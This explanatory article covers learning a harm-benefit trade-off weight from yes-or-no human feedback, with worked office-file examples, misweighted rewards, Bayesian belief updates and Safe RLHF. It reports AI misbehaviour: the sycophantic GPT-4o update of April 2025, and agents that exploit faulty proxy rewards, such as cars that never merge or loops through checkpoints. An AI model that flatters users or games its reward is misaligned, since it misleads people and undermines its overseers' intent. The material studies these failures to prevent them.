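# Learning an unknown reward trade-off from yes-or-no human feedback

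## The trade-off weight and the yes-or-no signal

Reward learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what a machine should aim for from people's actions and judgments. Much of it concerns trade-offs. A system that acts on someone's behalf usually has both wanted and unwanted effects, and to choose well it needs to know how much of an unwanted effect to accept for a given benefit. Its overseers seldom have a number ready for this, but they can look at something the system did, or proposes to do, and call it good or bad.

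*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. One of its examples is a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and splashes people nearby. Sometimes the car can avoid this by taking another route. But if every road to the destination has puddles, it has to trade travel time against splashing people, and the right balance depends on how much splashing its user will tolerate. The balance is harder still to strike when the task and the side effect are measured in different units, as they are here.

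### A model with one unknown

Suppose an AI agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions by itself) looks after an office's shared files. Each job it could do saves the staff some hours of searching and makes some documents go missing. Write b for the benefit, in hours saved, and h for the harm, in documents lost. The worth of the job, U, is then

U = b − λh

where λ, the Greek letter lambda, is the trade-off weight: the number of units of benefit that one unit of harm cancels. For the office manager, who oversees the agent, λ is 4. A lost document wipes out four saved hours. She may never have put it to herself that way, and she doesn't need to, so long as she judges as if she had. The agent knows the formula and can predict b and h for every job. It does not know the 4.

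Formulas of this shape are common in work on side effects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives a cautious AI the utility U = u − μR, where u rewards the assigned goal, R grows with the AI's impact on the world and μ sets how much low impact matters. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) puts most later proposals into one form, the specified reward minus λ times the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The paper points out that λ generally has to convert units as well, since documents can't be subtracted from hours without a conversion. The penalty in that form can count changes that nobody minds, whereas h counts only what the manager objects to. The office example is easier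 than the real problem in that respect, because somebody has already settled what harm is and how to measure it.

The model is also linear, so the fifth lost document counts exactly as much as the first, which may well be false of real managers. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, accept the same simplification for a far more serious problem, allocating donor hearts in the United States, where a policy has to balance deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant, geography and fairness. They show that without some such restriction, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. They also compared the weighted sum with language models that were given the participants' answers and written explanations, and none of the language models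 predicted more accurately. This is decent support for a weighted sum in one kind of decision, but it doesn't automatically carry over to others.

### What a yes or a no reveals

Sign-only feedback is an answer that says whether U is above or below zero and nothing about how far. Assume for now that the manager is a faithful judge, who calls a job good when U is positive and bad when it is negative, and never slips. "Good" then means

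b − λh > 0, so b > λh, so b/h > λ.

The last step divides by h, which is valid for any job that does some harm. The job's break-even ratio is b/h, the value of λ at which the job would have zero net value. The manager approves when this ratio is above her λ and disapproves when it is below. Four jobs illustrate this.

| Job | Hours saved (b) | Documents lost (h) | Break-even ratio (b/h) | Worth at λ = 4 (U) | Answer |
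|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old projects | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | good |
| Rename files by date | 9 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | good |
| Merge duplicate folders | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | −1 | bad |
| Rebuild the whole drive | 30 | 5 | 6 | 10 | good |

The agent never sees the U column. It can conclude that λ is below 4.5 from the "good" on the renaming, and that λ is above 3.5 from the "bad" on the merging. Rebuilding the drive is worth five times as much as archiving old projects, but both jobs have the same break-even ratio and get the same answer, so they give the agent the same information about λ.

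Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether treatments are worth their price to the health service, publicly applies such a test. It calculates what a treatment costs per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health) and compares the result with a threshold. This is the break-even test with the ratio inverted. The standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000, according to *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*. Marshall (2026) reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* that NICE has since raised it. Few overseers of AI systems have published a test this explicit.

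The agent asks the manager for a yes or no, which carries less information than a rating out of ten, mainly because people are bad at giving numerical ratings. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) starts from the observation that humans cannot reliably assign a numerical value to a robot's movement. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason for using yes-or-no labels on the output of language models: one person's 3 on a five-point scale can be another person's 4.

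### Comparisons have the same form

The agent can also ask which of two jobs is better. A comparison is an answer that says which option is better and not by how much. Take two options with benefits b₁ and b₂ and harms h₁ and h₂, and let the first be the more harmful one. The difference in worth is

U₁ − U₂ = (b₁ − b₂) − λ(h₁ − h₂).

This is the original formula with differences in place of b and h. The manager prefers the more harmful option exactly when the extra benefit divided by the extra harm exceeds λ. Renaming the files saves three more hours than archiving old projects and loses one more document. The ratio is 3, which is below her λ of 4, so she prefers archiving, even though she would call either job good if she saw it alone.

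A verdict on a single job compares that job with doing nothing, for which b, h and U are all zero. In the office model, this reference point is fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls the single verdict "critique" and warns that it has no grounding outside such models, because two people may have different ideas of what is acceptable and one person's idea may change during the day. Comparing two options supplies the reference point, which is one reason researchers favour it, but the survey also notes that each comparison conveys relatively little information.

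Robotics researchers usually model a robot's reward as a weighted sum of many features, such as speed or distance from people. The answer to a comparison is then the sign of the weighted sum of the differences in those features. Biyik and colleagues observe that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged. A manager who counted an hour as 2 and a lost document as 8 would give the same answers as one who counted them as 1 and 4. The office model therefore sets the weight of an hour at 1, which leaves only λ, the weight of a lost document.

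### Beliefs, reward models and RLHF

A probability distribution over λ lists the values λ might have and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Suppose the agent starts with five candidates, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with a probability of 0.2. (If λ could be any number in a range, the distribution would be a curve, and the area under the curve between two values would be the probability that λ lies between them.) The agent can use the distribution to predict the manager's answers. It gives a probability of 1 that she will approve of archiving, because its ratio of 6 exceeds every candidate, and a probability of 0.6 that she will approve of the merging, because its ratio of 3.5 exceeds three of the five candidates.

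A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score a system's outputs, because people cannot judge them all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard way to fit one to comparisons, which uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. The formula assumes that the chance of someone preferring one output to another depends only on its lead in score. The chance is 50% for a tie, about 73% for a lead of one point, and about 95% for a lead of three. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A reward model can also learn from yes-or-no reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained one on a million chatbot replies to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji. A missing heart is much weaker evidence than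 the manager's "bad", though, because users put hearts on only about one message in a thousand.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model provides that score. Liu and colleagues describe three stages for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate good human-written answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's own answers, and fit a reward model to the results. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty discourages the model from straying far from where it started, because it may otherwise find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

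λ is hard to find in this machinery. If a reward model had only two inputs, hours saved and documents lost, fitting it would produce two coefficients, and dividing the size of one by the other would give the exchange rate. The inputs to a real one are thousands of numbers from inside a language model (8,192 of them for the larger LLaMA model that Liu and colleagues list), and none of them carries the label "harm". The network still trades one consideration against another whenever it scores an answer, but nobody can simply read the rate off. Nor do the labels spell it out. Wang and colleagues remark that when people mark a reply as good or bad without giving reasons, the judgement rests on an unknown combination of principles.

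### Fixed, estimated and uncertain weights

The manager's λ is 4, regardless of what the agent uses in its place. The agent may use a fixed number, an estimate or a belief, and writers on the subject often call any of these "the weight".

When λ is fixed, someone has to choose it. Han and colleagues set the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3 in all their training runs, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the heart emoji. These weights are looser than an exchange rate because each objective had its own set of prompts. For side-effect penalties, Lindner and colleagues describe a common routine in which the designer starts with a high λ, which may make the agent do nothing at all, and lowers it until the behaviour looks right. The designer's judgement of the behaviour is a form of feedback, but λ no longer changes once the tuning stops. If λ is wrong, the result is misweighting,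 where the reward includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions.

An estimated λ is computed from people's answers. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant to make about 40 comparisons, narrowed down the weights that fit the answers, combined the participants' weights into one utility function, and then searched for the allocation policy that scored best on it. Their policy reached 95% of what was achievable with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for the current American rules. Both percentages are measured with the learned utility function, so they show how well the policy serves those weights, not how close the weights are to what people value. Statisticians can calculate a margin of error for an estimate, but an agent that receives only the number can't take it into account.

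A belief about λ is a full probability distribution over its possible values. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) treats each answer as an observation about the weights and updates the robot's belief by Bayes' rule. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee, but the teacher pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot's belief stays narrow for the weight on avoiding the laptop, which the teacher demonstrated well, and flat for the weight on distance from the person. In simulation, this belief did up to 30.8% better than the standard one when questions were few. Both robots in that comparison held beliefs, so the gain comes from a better-shaped belief and is not evidence that a belief works better than a single number.

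The folder merge, with b = 7 and h = 2, shows that a belief over λ gives the agent more information but may not change its decision. An agent with λ fixed or estimated at 3 values the merge at 7 − 6 = 1 and goes ahead. An agent with the five-candidate belief values it at 5, 3, 1, −1 or −3, depending on λ, and so can also assign a probability of 0.4 to the manager objecting. But if it acts on the average of those values, which is 1, it merges the folders too. All three agents are then wrong, because at the manager's λ of 4 the merge is worth −1.

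How far and in which direction should the agent's belief about λ move when the manager answers "good" or "bad"? And does holding a belief about λ instead of a single value keep the agent from committing to a wrong weight, or does that depend on how the agent uses the belief?

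## What a wrong fixed weight costs

Whether an agent should keep a belief about λ instead of a single fixed value depends on how much harm a wrong value does. Sometimes the designer's λ is far from the overseer's and the agent still makes every choice the overseer would have made. Adding just one option can make the same error do serious harm.

### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

Designers usually train an agent on a proxy reward, which is easier to measure or optimise than what they actually want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort the faults of such proxies into three types, which they illustrate with a city whose goals are short commutes and, to limit carbon emissions, little acceleration.

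With misweighting, only the proportions are wrong. The city's proxy might penalise acceleration too lightly, for example. A proxy with an ontological error measures a substitute for what matters, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error covers too narrow a domain. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The agent that looks after an office's files can go wrong in the same ways. It can treat a lost document as equal to one saved hour when the manager gives it more weight. It can count complaints about missing documents instead of the losses themselves, and so ignore a lost document that nobody has looked for yet. Or it can count losses only in this year's folders. A better value of λ fixes only the first problem.

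### When the error changes the choice

The same agent works in a second office, where the manager's λ is 2.6. The designer guessed that λ was 1 and fixed it at that value. The agent can do one of three jobs this week.

| Job | Hours saved (b) | Documents lost (h) | Worth at the designer's weight of 1 | Worth at the manager's 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the search index | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Compress old files | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
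| Move everything to a new drive | 12 | 6 | 6 | −3.6 |

The agent picks the move, which scores highest at a weight of 1. The move is worth −3.6 to the manager and the search index is worth 2, so she is 5.6 worse off than with the index. If the move is not available, the agent compresses the old files, which is worth 0.8 to her. The designer's error is still 1.6, but she is only 1.2 worse off than with the index.

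Which errors matter depends on the weights at which two jobs tie. As with comparisons, each of these weights is the extra benefit of the more harmful job divided by its extra harm. The search index and the compression tie at 4/2 = 2, the compression and the move at 6/4 = 1.5, and the search index and the move at 10/6, or about 1.67. So with any fixed weight below 1.5 the agent chooses the move, between 1.5 and 2 it chooses the compression, and above 2 it chooses the search index, as the manager would. The loss jumps from 0 to 1.2 as the fixed weight drops past 2, and to 5.6 as it drops past 1.5, rather than growing smoothly with the error. A designer who had fixed the weight at 2.1, or even at 50, would have lost nothing.

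A wrong weight is therefore harmless as long as the same option still ranks first. For a manager with a λ of 1.6, a fixed weight of 1.9 would swap second and third place, but the compression would still come first. If no two options tie at any weight between the wrong one and the true one, the whole ranking stays the same.

There is also a limit to how large the loss can get. Call the designer's weight w, the agent's choice (b′, h′) and the manager's best option (b\*, h\*). The agent made its choice because

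b′ − wh′ ≥ b\* − wh\*, so b\* − b′ ≤ w(h\* − h′).

The manager's loss is (b\* − λh\*) − (b′ − λh′), which equals (b\* − b′) − λ(h\* − h′). Putting the inequality into this gives

loss ≤ (λ − w)(h′ − h\*).

The loss is at most the error in the weight times the difference in harm between the two options. With the move available, the bound is 1.6 × 6 = 9.6, and without it, 1.6 × 2 = 3.2. The actual losses are smaller, but the bound shows why the third job matters so much. The designer controls only the error in the weight. The difference in harm depends on what the agent can do, and an agent that can do more will usually have more harmful options.

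A weight that is too high can also lead to a worse choice, though this menu doesn't show it. Suppose the agent could save 12 hours and lose only 2 documents. The manager would value that at 6.8. An agent with a fixed weight of 6 would value it at 0 and fix the search index instead, which the manager values 4.8 lower.

Definitions of a misspecified reward differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference, which would include a harmless swap of second and third place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the term only if the reward leads to behaviour worse than the best available. The compression job, with its loss of 1.2, would qualify. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term "reward hacking"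 for proxies that correlate with the true reward but lead to something worse than a reference policy, meaning some existing way of behaving. If the reference policy is to do nothing, this definition covers the move but not the compression job. Such distinctions matter, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), because one can know that a proxy sometimes prefers the worse of two policies without knowing whether the resulting behaviour is good, bad or catastrophic.

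### What happens as agents become more capable

If more capable agents have more extreme options, a fixed error in the reward should do more harm as capability grows. In 2022 Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments on this. They trained agents in four simulated environments on nine faulty proxy rewards, then graded them on the true reward. Depending on the environment, the agent drives some of the cars on a highway, tightens or loosens COVID social distancing rules, flies a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid, or gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude.

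| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
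| COVID | Penalises damage to health too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in the true reward, and in four of those the fall was sudden. When the proxy used average speed instead of commuting time, small networks learned to merge onto the highway, slightly slowing the other cars. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the people on the ramp stuck. The smaller networks' behaviour gave little warning of this.

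Misweighting looks like the mildest fault in the table, since only one of the four misweighted proxies failed, against four of the other five. That fits the derivation above, because a wrong proportion often doesn't change which option is best, but there are reasons not to rely on it. The result depends on how wrong the experimenters chose to make each weight. The Riverraid case also failed in another test, where they trained the agent for longer instead of enlarging it and the true reward rose at first and then fell. The boundary between the types is also partly a matter of wording. The COVID proxy that ignored political cost was a weighted sum of infections and social distancing, and leaving a term out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Someone who counted that case as misweighting would have two failures in five.

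A proxy can fail even if it usually agrees with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found that the two were clearly positively correlated in most of the cases where the agent exploited the difference between them. The correlation describes only the situations an agent has been in so far, and a stronger optimiser searches beyond them, where the correlation may not hold.

Other researchers have since used these environments to test remedies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that many failures arise because people misjudge how small rewards add up. In a racing game, a minor bonus for passing checkpoints can outweigh finishing the race if the agent can circle through them forever. Their method keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction. They train an agent, collect comparisons between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and adjust the reward mainly by lowering the score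 of the behaviour judged worse. On Pan and colleagues' environments, this needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although the answers came from a simulated judge. They prefer this to starting from a probability distribution over rewards, which people may find hard to supply. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train agents against the least favourable reward that is still suitably correlated with the proxy. In five environments, these agents did better in the worst case than agents trained on the proxy itself while staying near a reference policy.

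### Mixing quality with something spurious

The rise and fall in Riverraid has a simple mathematical counterpart in the training of language models. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, supposes that a reward model scores each reply by

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the reply's true quality, s is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, and α is the share of the score that goes to quality. Since s deserves no weight at all, this is a wrong measurement and a wrong weight at once.

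Gans works through a case with α = 0.6 and three possible replies.

| Reply | Chance before training | True quality (q) | Spurious feature (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, average quality is 0.743. Reward and quality are positively correlated because C is so rare. Training with the usual penalty for straying from the starting model multiplies the chance of each reply by e^(r/k), where k is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the chances to add up to 1. Gans shows that as k approaches zero, the chance of reply C approaches 1 and average quality falls to 0.4.

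At k = 0.05, the formula gives an average quality of about 0.86, well above the starting point, because training has mostly moved the model from B to A. Someone who tried only mild optimisation would therefore conclude that the reward works, but at k = 0.005 the formula gives an average quality of only about 0.55.

A and C are also nearly tied in this case, since they get the same reward when α is 8/13, or about 0.615. With α at 0.62 instead of 0.6, strong optimisation would have settled on the best reply. Gans proves a more general result for rewards that weight several criteria. If a developer trains on one set of weights and users care about another, the loss under strong optimisation disappears only if both sets have the same best replies. When the right weights are uncertain or likely to change, Gans advises keeping them out of training and applying them when choosing among the finished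 model's outputs. Training on the weights can still be better where choosing among many outputs is too slow or expensive.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers have published rewards with badly wrong weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, and examined 10 of them closely. Nine of the 10 gave enough detail to compare the reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the reward for a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed got the higher reward.

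The second test is a form of the break-even test. Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before it would earn more reward by staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. It breaks even at nine completed trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards favoured driving until a car crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. These were research projects, mostly in simulators, and one was a racing game, so nobody was about to use the rewards on real roads. But although the designers had included a penalty for crashes, its weight relative to the rest of the reward was wrong by several orders of magnitude.

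A weight like that can survive when designers tune the reward by trial and error, because it may work in the situations they try and fail elsewhere. The eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had all adjusted the weights or terms this way until the car drove acceptably. In the office, a designer who tests the agent on only the search index and the compression will be content with a weight of 2.1. If a job then comes up that saves 14 hours and loses 5 documents, the agent values it at 3.5 and takes it. The job is worth 1 to the manager, who would have preferred the search index.

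One defence of lenient crash penalties is that a heavy penalty may teach a car never to move, because the car crashes often while it is learning. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This solves the learning problem but still requires somebody to know the true value.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

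The best-known case in a deployed system involves yes-or-no feedback. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the signals and "their relative weighting" shape the models' behaviour. The update it describes included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes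 the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Adding a new signal can change which reply scores higher overall, even if the old signal and its weight stay the same. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 1, and a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower on it than a frank one, so the frank reply ranks first. If we then add users' ratings with a weight of 0.5, and the flattering reply scores 0.7 higher on those, it gains 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 relative to the frank reply. This is more than the 0.3 deficit, so the flattering reply now ranks first.

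OpenAI does not say whether its signals combine in this way. It doesn't disclose the weights from before or after the update, how many signals there were, or what the main one measured. So outsiders can't tell whether the problem was misweighting, where a smaller weight on the ratings would have been fine, or an ontological error, where the ratings were the wrong thing to measure at any substantial weight. OpenAI's description fits a mixture of both, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. By contrast, Han and colleagues, who trained on heart emojis at Meta, published the weights they tried.

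OpenAI's checks before launch mostly missed the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. Users' approval was a poor check because the error came partly from rewarding what users liked.

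### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer who doesn't trust any fixed weight can instead set a limit on harm and let the training process find the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for language models. Crowdworkers ranked answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. From these judgements the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, with the zero of the cost scale at the boundary between safe and unsafe. The language model then had to

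maximise the average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a number the designer picks. A larger d makes the limit stricter. During training, the language model maximises reward minus a multiplier times cost. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the second office sets a limit of one lost document a week on average, and the multiplier starts at 1. The agent chooses the move and loses six documents, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 1.5, the agent switches to compressing files and loses two, which is still too many. Past 2, the agent switches to the search index and loses none, so the multiplier falls. The multiplier ends up hovering around 2, and the agent divides its weeks about equally between compression and the search index.

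The multiplier has settled at the weight where two of the available jobs tie, not at the manager's λ of 2.6, which played no part in the process. The average week is now worth 1.4 to her, compared with −3.6 under the designer's fixed weight and 2 under the best choice. With a limit of three documents, the multiplier would settle around 1.5, the agent would mix compressions and moves, and the average week would be worth −0.3. The limit therefore determines the trade-off, and choosing a good one still requires judging what a lost document is worth. A limit can be easier to state than an exchange rate, and easier to check afterwards, but the right limit also changes with the options. A limit of zero leads to the manager's preferred choice among these three jobs, but it would also rule out the job that saves 12 hours and loses 2 documents, which she would value at 6.8.

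In Dai and colleagues' experiments, three rounds of this training cut the share of harmful answers on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. The rounds also added new data and new adversarial prompts, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the moving multiplier. A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Extreme weights led to a loss of helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjusted multiplier when GPT-4 judged the results. However, the weights tested were widely spaced, with none between 2 and 5. Agreement among the crowdworkers was another reason to keep the two judgements separate. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on a single overall preference, perhaps because they weighed the two differently.

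The limit depends on the designer's judgement in choosing d and on the crowdworkers' judgement of whether each answer is safe, because their labels set the point from which the limit is measured. Because the limit applies to the average, some answers can still exceed it. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to cover every answer, but relaxed it to an average because the stricter version was hard to train.

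Later papers change how the limit works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model will respect the limit, and adds a probabilistic one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model writes its answer, without changing the trained model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

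Weights can also change during training without a limit to guide them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They object to fixed weights partly on geometrical grounds, because no fixed weight can select certain options. If compressing the old files saved only 4.5 hours, for example, it would beat the search index only at weights below 1.25 and the move only at weights above 1.875, so no fixed weight would select it. A limit of two documents would select it. The restriction on fixed weights does no harm to a manager whose values follow U = b − λh, because she would never want that job either, but it matters for overseers whose values are not a weighted sum.

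One of Lu and colleagues' two methods starts from weights that a person supplies and boosts the reward whenever training reaches a new combination of results that no earlier one beats on every objective. With one of the three training algorithms they tried, and weights that favoured accuracy, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and the answers became shorter. With equal weights, accuracy fell to 82.5%. The other method sets the weights itself, shifting them towards whichever objective currently contributes most to the model's improvement. The weights therefore depend on what the model can still learn, not on anyone's view of what brevity is worth.

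## How a single answer changes the agent's belief

In the second office, the designer's weight of 1 and the limit on lost documents were both set without the manager's judgement. Suppose the agent drops both and instead shows her proposed jobs, which she calls good or bad. Her λ is still 2.6. The agent starts with a uniform belief about λ between 0 and 8, so ranges of equal length get equal probability. For example, the range from 2 to 3 gets 1/8, and the range from 4 to 8 gets 1/2. The manager answers three times.

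| Job | Hours saved (b) | Documents lost (h) | Break-even ratio | Worth at λ = 2.6 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate files | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | good |
| Move everything to a new drive | 12 | 6 | 2 | −3.6 | bad |
| Compress old files | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | good |

After each answer the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

new probability of λ = (old probability of λ × probability of the answer, given λ) / overall probability of the answer.

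The denominator is the same for every λ and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. So the agent multiplies the old probability of each value by the chance that a manager with that value would have given this answer, then rescales. The result is the posterior, which becomes the old probability when the next answer arrives. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, updates a robot's belief this way, under the stated assumption that each answer depends only on the question and the weights, not on earlier answers. A manager who approves a job because she has just turned two down would break that assumption.

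The agent's response model determines the chance of each answer given λ. The same three answers lead to quite different beliefs depending on which mistakes the agent thinks the manager makes.

### A judge who never errs

A faithful judge approves of removing the duplicates with probability 1 if her λ is below 4 and with probability 0 if it is above. After her "good" on this action, the agent therefore multiplies its belief in every value above 4 by zero and rescales, which leaves a uniform belief between 0 and 4. The "bad" on the move removes everything below 2, and the "good" on the compression removes everything above 3. The agent's belief is now uniform between 2 and 3, because each answer rules out some values and leaves the rest in the same proportions as before.

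*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) measures such cuts in bits. A cut that halves the belief counts as one bit, and one that removes three quarters of it counts as two. The bits from successive answers add because the surviving fractions multiply. The manager's three answers each removed half of what was left, so they total three bits and leave an eighth of the original range.

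An answer can narrow the belief without moving it closer to the truth, as Mirenzi and Admoni also point out. If the manager's λ had been 3.9, her correct "good" on the duplicates would have moved the posterior mean from 4 to 2, much further from the true value.

This response model fails if the manager ever makes a mistake. If she had wrongly called the compression bad, the agent would have concluded that λ was between 3 and 4. The true value, 2.6, would have had a probability of zero, and no later answer could have raised it, since zero times anything is zero. If she had then approved of another job with a ratio of 3, no value of λ would have fit all her answers, and the agent would have had to divide by zero.

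### A judge who errs one time in ten

Suppose instead that the manager gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever the job. The probability of "good" is then 0.9 if λ is below the job's ratio and 0.1 if λ is above it. The first two answers change the belief as follows.

| Range of λ | Starting probability | Chance of "good" at ratio 4 | Chance of "bad" at ratio 2 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
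| 0 to 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0225 | 1/12 |
| 2 to 4 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2025 | 3/4 |
| 4 to 8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 1/6 |

The products add up to 0.27, and dividing each by 0.27 gives the last column. A faithful judge's answers would have left no probability outside the range from 2 to 4. Here a quarter remains outside it, because the manager may have made a mistake in one of the two answers. The agent only ever multiplies by 0.9 or 0.1, so it can make a value very improbable but can never rule one out. This also lets it recover from a mistake. A "good" and a later "bad" on the same job cancel out exactly, since together they multiply every value of λ by 0.9 once and by 0.1 once.

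The third answer, "good" at a ratio of 3, raises the probability of a value between 2 and 3 from 37.5% to 72.3%. It also raises the probability of a value between 0 and 2 from 8.3% to 16.1%, because approval at 3 is evidence for every value below 3, including those that became doubtful when the manager turned down the move.

An influential use of constant errors is in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people compared short clips of a simulated agent's behaviour. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because human raters sometimes err even when one clip is far better. A random answer is right half the time, so this implies wrong answers in about 5% of the clearest cases. Slips of the finger and misread questions probably do happen at the same rate however clear the choice is. It is less plausible that the one-in-ten judge is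 no more likely to err on the compression, which is worth 0.8 to her, than on the move, which is worth −3.6.

### A judge who errs more often in close cases

The logistic response model makes errors more likely near break-even. It is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling, applied to a choice between doing the job and doing nothing:

P("good") = 1 / (1 + e^(−βU)), where U = b − λh.

β, the Greek letter beta, is the judge's reliability. At β = 0 she answers at random, and as β grows she approaches a faithful judge. With β = 1, this manager would approve of removing the duplicates 94% of the time, of the compression 69% of the time, and of the move only 3% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues explain where such formulas come from. The person perceives the value of each option with a random disturbance and picks whichever looks better at that moment. One assumption about the disturbances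 leads to the logistic curve, and the assumption that they follow a normal distribution leads to a similar S-shaped curve, the Thurstone model.

With all three answers included, the beliefs compare as follows.

| Range of λ | Start | Never errs | Errs one time in ten | Errs more in close cases (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 25% | 0% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| 2 to 3 | 12.5% | 100% | 72.3% | 63.5% |
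| 3 to 4 | 12.5% | 0% | 8.0% | 23.2% |
| 4 to 8 | 50% | 0% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

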